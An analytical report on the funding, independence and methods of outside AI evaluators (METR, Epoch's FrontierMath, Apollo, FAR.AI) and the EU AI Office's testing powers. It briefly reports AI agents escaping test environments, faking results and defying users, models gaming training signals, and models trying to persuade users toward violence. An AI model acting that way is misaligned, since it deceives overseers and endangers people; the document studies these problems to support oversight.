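In May, OpenAI agreed that it would have no right to approve METR's text, but in June it again had that right over a report on a single model. METR has since carried out a second round of risk assessment, from August to October 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host embedded evaluators.

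### The Hugging Face attack and the Senate

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research, another alignment non-profit, to examine how its agents had behaved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had been explicit that the review would be brief and limited to specific questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted much deeper investigations, in which outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents had defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

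The two non-profits published their analysis in late August, alongside OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names the researchers as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, an American news site, objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and could work with groups such as METR. This would remedy METR's main weakness, which is that it has the expertise to investigate but cannot force companies to cooperate.

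On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI agent attacks, which the Senate Homeland Security Committee announced in *Rogue AI* (2026). In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he told senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had actually seen AI systems do. His written evidence covered the attack, similar problems across the industry and ways to anticipate new ones.

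OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The senators did hear from METR, which OpenAI had allowed to examine the incident. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) also describes senators' interest in product liability and transparency. Neither account attributes a change in the law to METR's evidence.

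### Advice to governments

METR has advised American officials since 2023, when it answered a government consultation on AI accountability. It later commented on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, on a proposed reporting rule for AI developers and on the White House's AI action plan. It belongs to a NIST consortium and California's cybersecurity task force, and works with the UK's AI Security Institute, which also helps fund it.

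METR has probably influenced policy most through the companies. In September 2023 it promoted "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. SB 53 made this voluntary practice, which METR helped to design, part of California law, though METR did not bring this about alone.

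### Whether evaluators help the companies they test

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, who come from the same AI safety movement as METR, think that organisations like it do more harm than good. Evaluators test models for free, and developers can then cite the tests as a sign that they are responsible and still ignore the results. Developers also choose who gets access, when and on what terms, which gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism.

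METR concedes much of this. It has repeatedly told readers not to mistake its work for oversight, and it admitted that its relationships with companies affected the four-developer assessment. It argues in its defence that trying out evaluations now will make stricter arrangements possible later. The Anthropic review supports METR to some extent, because METR criticised a developer that could have vetoed the criticism. But fewer people see a warning in a footnote than hear that an outside group has tested a model, and METR cannot control how a developer uses its name.

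The same critics argue that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side. They say a company building something that might kill people should have to show that it is safe, whereas an evaluation lets the company carry on until somebody else shows that it is dangerous. American law generally lets a developer release a model without proving its safety to anyone, and would do so even if METR did not exist. Supporters of evaluation argue that a legislature will find it easier to require safety tests if people already know how to run them.

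METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to what the critics want, since Anthropic has to make a case for safety and METR looks for weaknesses in it. In May 2026, however, METR found the case inadequate and supplied the missing evidence itself, partly with its donors' money. Under a strict burden of proof, Anthropic would have had to provide that evidence before releasing the model.

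### Leicht's worry about suspected collaboration

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht supports evaluations but fears that they will lose political credibility. Alarming test results can help a developer market its model, because a model that is frighteningly good at hacking is also an impressive product. If developers promote such results and evaluators gain attention from them, opponents of regulation can accuse the two of hyping AI together.

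The GPT-5.6 Sol report is a good counterexample. METR could have led with a time horizon of more than 270 hours, which would have attracted a lot of attention and made OpenAI look good. Instead, it used its standard method, which gave 11.3 hours, and told readers not to rely on either figure.

Leicht's argument about money is stronger. He observes that the same philanthropic funders often support both evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations, so the lobbyists are in effect promoting work for their sister organisations. METR's refusal of company money does not answer this objection, which concerns its donors. Publishing the size of each large donation, and the donor's holdings in AI companies where known, would at least let critics base their arguments on facts.

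He suggests turning evaluators into ordinary businesses, hired by governments or civil society groups with no stake in the evaluation industry. That would separate testing from campaigning, provided developers did not become the customers.

Leicht also warns that everyone will get used to ignoring evaluations if worrying results never delay a release. He would like each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, from unrestricted release to no release. In its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR judges whether the model reached a danger threshold but does not recommend whether OpenAI should release it.

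## FrontierMath and the system cards: who pays for outside evaluation

METR takes no fees from AI developers. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that measures AI progress, has done paid work for several of them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch to build FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and received most of the problems and answers. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support until the day OpenAI announced a record score on the test.

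### How the funding came to light

Epoch announced FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The mathematicians signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email. A model that has seen a problem and its answer in training can score well without being able to do the mathematics, so secrecy was part of the benchmark's appeal.

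On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. The previous best was 2%, according to The Decoder. About seven hours before the announcement, Epoch had uploaded a new version of its FrontierMath paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions did not mention OpenAI. In January a post on LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed this out and reported that many of the mathematicians still did not know who had paid for their work.

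Epoch then disclosed the main terms of the contract, which appear in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would see only the problems.
- Epoch could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
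- Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement and got an answer in time for the o3 announcement.
- Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It told some of them, without naming the company.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch accepted the blame in a comment under the LessWrong post. He wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder and made openness with its contributors a "non-negotiable part" of the deal. He also disclosed that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the material. One of the mathematicians replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

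Besiroglu's comment gave the impression that the set of 50 problems already existed. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had written on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the set and had not yet verified OpenAI's 25% score. The economist Paul Romer quoted Glazer's admission in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, a scathing blog post about the "collapse" of FrontierMath.

### What OpenAI's access did, and what it made possible

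The clearest harm was to the mathematicians. Some would probably have refused to help an AI company build a test for its own models, or would have asked for more money, and Epoch took that choice away. The public was also misled, since people reasonably assumed that no developer could see the problems. OpenAI also had access to the problems that its competitors lacked.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI used the problems to inflate its score. It could have trained o3 on them, or it could have used the answers to test dozens of experimental versions of the model and keep whichever scored best. A developer that did only the latter could truthfully say that it never trained on the test. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, also denied this, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". His denial is somewhat more plausible because the problems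 had existed for only a few months when OpenAI announced o3. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, was unconvinced. "If they are not transparent, we should not take them seriously," he told Fortune's newsletter (Meyer, 2025).

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored lower than OpenAI had reported. BusinessGhana relayed several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better tools, and the two organisations had used different sets of problems, one with 180 and the other with 290. ARC Prize, which runs another AI benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, said that the public model was a different and smaller one. The December score therefore still comes only from OpenAI.

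Epoch's best check is to compare how a model scores on problems OpenAI has the solutions to and on problems whose solutions Epoch has withheld. A model that had learned the answers should do much worse on the second group. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the figures for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Part of the benchmark | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch has kept them back |
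|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 52% solved | 42% solved |
| Tier 4, the hardest (48 problems) | 25% solved | 55% solved |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, and in Tier 4 the model did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same tendency. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the 20 that Epoch had kept back.

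These results count against large-scale cheating, but the check is not very sensitive. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch had held back the solutions to only 53 problems, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 7.6 percentage points. The comparison would probably have missed a real ten-point advantage for OpenAI. OpenAI also had the text of those 53 problems and could in principle have paid someone to solve them.

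The benchmark also contained errors, which led Epoch AI to correct or remove 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The errors affected the scores of every developer's models and may well have distorted them more than OpenAI's access did.

### What Epoch changed

Epoch still runs FrontierMath, which Romer had declared dead. Epoch now states on the results pages that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It has also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work.

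Epoch AI built its next mathematics benchmark on different terms. FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in July 2026, consists of problems that no human had solved when Epoch selected them. Each comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns the benchmark and sells anyone access to the verifiers. Epoch has also committed to granting that access uniformly and giving no buyer exclusive rights (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*).

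At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer of the verifiers. The problems are unsolved, so OpenAI cannot train a model on their solutions, which was the main worry about the older benchmark. But a company that has bought the verifiers can check its experimental models as often as it likes, while a competitor that has not must wait for Epoch's results.

Epoch AI now publishes a list of its donors and clients, *Funders*, which shows how much each large donor gave but not what clients such as OpenAI paid. It also discloses that Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, so Epoch profits a little when the industry it measures does well.

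OpenAI's payment was probably small compared with the donations Epoch received. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. Epoch's largest donor, the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gave it $4.1 million in April 2024 and $8.5 million a year later. Epoch's contract with OpenAI still gave OpenAI ownership of the problems and let it decide when Epoch could mention the company's name. An evaluator's total income from developers is therefore a poor guide to how much control those developers have over a particular test.

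### 519 evaluations in 75 system cards

FrontierMath attracted attention because someone noticed a line in a paper. Most outside evaluations reach the public through system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, matched each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation responsible for it and to that organisation's funders.

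Developers ran 68% of these evaluations internally. About 166 were external, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from a developer they help to evaluate. The researchers found that these evaluators often share funders, drawn from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

Some concentration would occur by chance. If twenty evaluators each picked one of ten funders at random, the average funder would support two evaluators, but a few would support four or five and others none. The researchers therefore compared actual funding with random allocation and found that actual funding was significantly more concentrated.

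This standard is easy to beat because few foundations care about AI evaluation and their budgets vary widely, so nobody would expect them to share the work evenly. The test confirms the concentration but doesn't show whether it biases anyone's results. Finding that out would require comparing the findings of evaluators with different funders.

The 68% figure counts evaluations without weighting them by effort, so a quick run of a standard benchmark counts as much as weeks of work by an outside team. The researchers could also map only what evaluators and funders disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that system cards sometimes omit outside evaluators' names and methods. Readers cannot trace the funding of an evaluator that is not named.

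Internal evaluations can be honest. Epoch AI compared the scores developers reported on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs, and most matched closely. But developers know that anyone can rerun GPQA on a released model and catch them exaggerating. Outsiders can't rerun a company's private tests of an unreleased model, which include many of the most important safety tests.

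### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the most important donor in this field. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In May 2026 it expected to grant about $1 billion that year across all its causes, including AI, according to the Substack article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. In 2024 it granted $28 million for technical AI safety, including about $19 million for evaluations and benchmarks (Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*).

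Epoch depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, which gave it about $47.8 million between 2022 and October 2026. The latest grant was $22.7 million. Epoch's other listed donors have given far less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for instance, gave $646,000 in 2026. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, Epoch would struggle to find a replacement.

Open Philanthropy's influence extends to tests that governments run. It noted that the British and American AI institutes had used benchmarks it funded when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. These included tasks written by METR and Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Readers of a government report might not realise that a private foundation had paid for some of the tests.

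Coefficient Giving also has ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested early in the company, and Bass based his accusation against METR on the stake he says Good Ventures holds in it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's co-founders may also become a source of funding, because they have made a large charitable pledge. They have named no recipients, but *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that their careers began in the same philanthropic network that supports AI safety research.

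There is no evidence that Coefficient Giving has asked an evaluator to treat Anthropic leniently. Doing so would also be a poor way to protect an investment, since evaluators publish much of their work and their staff would talk about the request. A funder's priorities are more likely to affect which tests exist, which shapes what the public knows even if no one suppresses a finding. Open Philanthropy's programme was about catastrophic risks, so researchers could apply for money to measure how well a model could hack a bank, but had to look elsewhere for money to test whether the bank's chatbot deceives its customers.

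Concentrated funding has some advantages. Coefficient Giving can pay for years of work that has no obvious customer, and without it there would be far fewer outside evaluators. But Leicht's complaint about philanthropists who fund both evaluators and the groups lobbying for evaluations is harder to dismiss when one funder is this dominant.

### Apollo Research, which charges developers

Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate. It tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that their developer doesn't share. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders.

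Evaluators have a reasonable case for charging developers. When METR evaluates a model for free, its donors bear a cost that the developer could easily afford. A fee moves that cost to the company that profits from the model and makes the evaluator less dependent on a handful of foundations.

Credit rating carries the same danger. Under the "issuer-pays" model, the company that issues a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest rating to many mortgage securities that later failed.

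Apollo Research has published four rules to limit such conflicts. It does not accept payment that depends on the outcome of its work. It takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, apart from the contracts themselves. Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

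These are sensible rules, and the ban on investments matters more now that Apollo can have shareholders. But they leave a large gap, because a fixed fee stops a developer from paying extra for a good result but not from rewarding a friendly evaluator with the next contract. None of the four rules limits how much of Apollo's income may come from one customer. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, an American non-profit that also tests models for developers, caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10% of its annual total and says it has rejected contracts that restricted its right to publish. An organisation with that cap can afford to lose a developer's business, but donors or governments have to provide most of the other 90%.

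Apollo's record gives some reassurance. Together with OpenAI, it has published research, probably unwelcome to the company, showing that OpenAI's models can increasingly favour what they predict will score well in training over what users or OpenAI's own leaders want. In November 2026 the two announced a closer arrangement, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.

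Apollo's products create a newer conflict of interest. Evaluations are now only its second research priority, behind the study of how scheming might arise in future models, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). The company was also hiring product engineers for its monitoring team, and its website advertises a product called Watcher. Businesses have more reason to buy monitoring if they believe their AI agents may deceive them. In September 2026 Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. He may be right, and he held similar views before he had anything to sell, but senators should know about the product when they weigh his advice.

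*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) recognises both problems, noting that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when developers pay them and when they sell developers other services. It also mentions minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, proposed in 2025. These cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and recusal, much as Apollo's own rules do. But evaluators wrote the conditions for themselves, and a developer that dislikes them can hire another evaluator.

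### Government money

Government funding avoids some of these problems. A public evaluator doesn't depend on contracts from developers, and no donor can close it by changing priorities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, calls for governments and philanthropists to pay for much more continuous testing outside the developers. It lists METR, Epoch, Apollo and RAND itself among the organisations already doing parts of this work, so RAND could benefit from the advice.

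Governments that test AI systems have interests too. They may want an AI company to build a data centre in their country, or their armed forces may be among its customers. An election can quickly change a government institute's purpose. Governments also keep secrets more easily than charities do. According to CEPA, a think tank, the United States runs some of its evaluations through the Commerce Department and, since June 2026, has run others through a classified process. Classified tests may help officials a great deal, because they let a government examine dangerous abilities that nobody should describe in public, but they don't help a hospital or a bank choose a model.

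Epoch also has several kinds of funder. It has advised the EU AI Office and a British ministry and worked for developers, but most of its money comes from donations. Having several kinds of funder makes an evaluator harder for any one of them to control, provided that it could survive losing the largest. By that measure, Epoch is more exposed to Coefficient Giving than to OpenAI.

### What evaluation reports leave out

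Readers can weigh these pressures only if evaluators disclose them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) checked how often they do, using 20 evaluation reports on advanced models that developers and outside evaluators published between 2023 and early 2025. It scored each report on nine points, giving 2 for thorough coverage of a point, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none. The scores measure only disclosure, so an evaluator that admitted to having no outside review, and explained why, would get full marks for review.

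| What the report should explain | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Their assumptions | 0.56 |
| Their access to the model, and their time and resources | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

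The reports did worst on selection and payment. Seventeen of the 20 disclosed nothing about either, and the other three, all from developers, covered them only minimally. All seven reports from outside evaluators (three from METR, three from the UK's AI Security Institute and one from Apollo) scored zero on selection and payment. Only three of the seven gave even minimal information about access and resources, which matters because an evaluator with two days and a restricted model may miss things that a team with two months would find.

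Staufer and colleagues judged each report on its own and gave no credit to an evaluator that explained its funding elsewhere on its website. That is a little harsh on METR, but it is the right test for a reader who has only the report. Disclosure has improved in places since then. For example, METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report opens with a note on independence.

Some of the missing information is legitimately private. A small evaluator may not want to publish its prices, and individual testers may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details and describing the testers' backgrounds only as a group. A report can still state whether the developer chose the evaluator, paid it, and could change the text. ISED, a Canadian government department, proposes in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators share enough for others to judge the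 quality and limits of their work. This advice is voluntary, so an evaluator that ignores it faces no consequences unless its clients or readers start to insist on it.

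## The EU AI Office and the non-profits that build its tests

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself and require changes. It has hired outside contractors, including non-profits from the alignment field, to build many of the tests it needs. Private donors have paid for some of the work.

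### What the Office can demand

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, traces these powers to three articles of the AI Act:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and other information.
- Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can ask for access to the model and even its source code. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the testing, provided they are independent of every AI provider.
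- Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

A company that ignores a formal request for information can expect a second request and then a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules themselves.

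The Office also has several ways to hear about problems. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Office to systemic risks, according to the European Commission.

These powers cover the duties of model providers. Data protection authorities and other national regulators are mainly responsible for enforcing most of the provisions in LARA, Aithos' test of twelve models, so a regulator impressed by LARA's results might not have the power to act on them.

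### The Code's rule on outside evaluators

Providers of the most powerful models can sign the Code of Practice to show they meet their duties, or comply in some other way. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that need particular attention under the Code: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company that signs must test its models for systemic risks and, with two exceptions, have qualified, independent outsiders test them too. It can skip the outside test if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been fully assessed. It can also skip the test if it started looking for testers early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint anybody suitable. In that case it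 must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception makes sense for minor updates, although the company itself makes the comparison. The second is easier to abuse, because a developer that offered two days of access and demanded a veto over the report might well find no suitable evaluators.

The Code also says that, after release, companies should give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to a version with few safeguards. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. These rules would help a group like METR, which currently has to negotiate such terms with each developer.

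Martino Lena argues that the Code leaves too much for the companies to define. For example, when OpenAI tested the dangerous abilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted every refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious, but a competitor that counted refusals as failures could report a much less dangerous model from identical transcripts. Outside evaluators would get the same discrepancy if they applied each company's own standard. Lena wants the Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, so that they would have to disclose each one.

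### Six contracts for outside expertise

The Office could also rely less on the companies' standards by developing its own tests. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for this work in six lots. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total value at €9.08 million, and licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), a Romanian listing of the July notice, at €9.33 million. The money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

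Five of the lots each cover one type of risk. Four of these risks are named in the Code, and the fifth type is "sociotechnical" risks, such as damage to democratic processes. The sixth lot is for software to test AI agents. The European Commission's notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, describes similar tasks for all five risk lots. Contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the danger becomes serious. They then build new tests, adapt existing public ones and write a standard procedure for using them. The Office can also order special studies, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

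The new tests are to be "private to the Commission". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions, but it also stops outsiders from finding errors like those in FrontierMath. A provider facing a fine over a secret test would have good reason to demand to see it.

FAR.AI, the American non-profit that caps its income from developers at 10%, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year project with two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors: GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI also does red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, had one earlier big government contract of this kind, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio (2026)).

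One winner, Technopolis Group, is a consultancy rather than a non-profit. It is working on sociotechnical risks. It had already helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, so it knows the rules well but may be slower than a newcomer to notice their gaps.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* doesn't disclose how much FAR.AI will receive. If the Commission had divided the tender's €9.08 million equally between lots, each would be worth about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years, and six organisations would share that in the CBRN lot. In six months of 2026, METR alone raised commitments worth several times the whole tender, so the Commission is buying expertise cheaply.

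FAR.AI also tests models for developers. This creates a conflict of interest, because it is building secret tests for a regulator while it can take work from companies that the regulator may test. The 10% cap limits the financial pressure but does not prevent leaks. FAR.AI could reduce that risk by using separate staff for the two kinds of work, but its announcement does not mention doing so. It is also unclear whether a contractor that only builds tests must meet the strict independence condition in Article 92, which covers experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model.

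### Will a model try to persuade people to do harm?

FAR.AI had built a public manipulation test before it won this work. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) presents the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures how often a model tries to persuade someone to believe or do something, but not whether it succeeds.

A system prompt instructs the tested model to persuade a user of a particular statement. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out rejecting the statement, with a belief in it of 20 or less out of 100. The two models talk for three rounds. GPT-4o also judges whether each message was an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model identifies refusals.

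The 600 statements are divided into six groups of 100. Some are harmless facts or opinions, such as the opinion that cake is better than pie. Others are controversial views, conspiracy theories or arguments for weakening human control of AI. The last group covers extreme acts that almost everyone condemns: violence, human trafficking, mass murder, torture and the sexual abuse of children.

The researchers had good reasons to measure attempts. They could not ethically try to recruit real people into a terrorist group, and simulated people are a poor guide to how real people would react. A message that fails to persuade one reader may still persuade another, particularly if somebody sends it to a million people.

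Every model argued for the harmless statements. On the extreme ones, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 cases, yet it refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. OpenAI had evidently trained the model not to help a user commit a crime, but the training did not reliably stop it from encouraging someone to commit one.

Three researchers checked the judge by labelling a sample of messages themselves. The judge agreed with their majority verdict in 84% of cases overall and 77% for the extreme topics. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which removes it:

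kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.66 overall and 0.55 for the extreme topics. That is decent but not high. The sample was harder than a normal run because it left out obvious refusals and deliberately included unusual cases.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Other experiments by Kowal and colleagues put GPT-4o's rate on extreme topics at 64% and, averaged over the five types of act, at about 69%. When five models judged the same conversations, their figures ranged from 56% to 65%. With 100 statements and a rate near 60%, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two models is weak evidence that they really differ.

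As with LARA, a high score shows that a safeguard is weak, not that anyone has broken the AI Act. A weak safeguard matters for a provider's duty to assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation. To use the result in a case, the Office would need a realistic scenario in which someone exploits the weakness and a threshold for how much manipulation is too much. A task force on the Code of Practice has discussed how to define such scenarios, with input from research organisations, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

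### Google's improvement, and what happened next

FAR.AI showed its results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Kowal, Timm and colleagues wrote in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (August 2025) that Google had quickly started work on the problem, and that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 attempted persuasion on extreme topics at least 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 almost never attempted it.

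Google's improvement didn't last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models and found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

| Model | How often it tried to persuade on extreme topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% to 69% |
| Claude 4 Opus | About 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% to 35% |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Close to 0% |
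| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |

The last two rows show that Gemini 3 Pro's result depended on how it was tested, which complicates FAR.AI's headline that Gemini had "worsened". When the model reasoned at length before answering, it did slightly better than the older model. The standard prompt includes two sentences telling the model that it is taking part in a research study and should persuade "as if your life depends on it". Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 75%, which is still very high.

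Kowal and colleagues report that Google's own safety assessment also found Gemini 3 Pro more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was better at manipulating. They object that the estimated odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, and that Google's test had too few participants to confirm or rule out a difference. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the model had become more persuasive.

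FAR.AI's disclosure probably prompted Google to work on the problem, since FAR.AI was in contact with the company and reported its response. It is less clear whether that work caused the 50-point fall, because Gemini's score rose and fell sharply between releases with no overall trend, so some of the improvement may have been chance. OpenAI and Anthropic also received the results and have kept their models' rates low since, but they may already have been training their next models to refuse such requests.

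### Donors who pay for a regulator's tests

Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, cited the Google result in explaining why it was funding FAR.AI. The charity's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) credits the disclosure with the 50-point cut and with leading Google to build its own manipulation tests, but doesn't mention Gemini 3 Pro's regression, which FAR.AI had made public in February.

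The charity gave FAR.AI $500,000 for evaluations that the non-profit is developing for the AI Office's manipulation consortium. It gave another $200,000 to Apart Research, a non-profit running a six-month task force on manipulation tests for the Office. The two grants made up about 60% of what the charity's global catastrophic risks fund reported giving to frontier AI projects in that half-year.

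FAR.AI therefore has both a public contract and a private grant for its work on manipulation. If the six lots were of equal value, the $500,000 grant would equal roughly a third of what the Commission is spending on manipulation over three years. Founders Pledge does not say whether the Office asked for the help.

The charity argues that the Office had a mandate but too few people and too little time. The dates support the claim about time. The Commission published the tender notice in July 2025, with bids due on 25 August, and FAR.AI announced its selection in February 2026, six months before the Office's powers took effect. A foundation can approve a grant in weeks, whereas a public body that wants to spend more usually has to run another procurement procedure. Without the grants, the Office might have begun enforcement with weaker tests, which would have benefited any developer with a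 manipulative model.

The first point is harder to judge. The Office had some expertise of its own. In July 2025 it was one of three members of an international network that ran tests of AI agents' hacking abilities, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Founders Pledge also raises money by describing gaps that donors can fill. But running a hacking test does not prepare the Office to measure manipulation, and the Commission probably would not have put out a tender for six kinds of outside help if it had enough staff.

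Private money can still distort a regulator's priorities even if nobody tampers with a result. Founders Pledge chose to support work on manipulation, and its five grants included nothing specifically for the Office's work on sociotechnical risks. If donors keep adding money to the lots they care about, the Office will have its best tests for the dangers that worry philanthropists, which might not be the ones European voters would choose.

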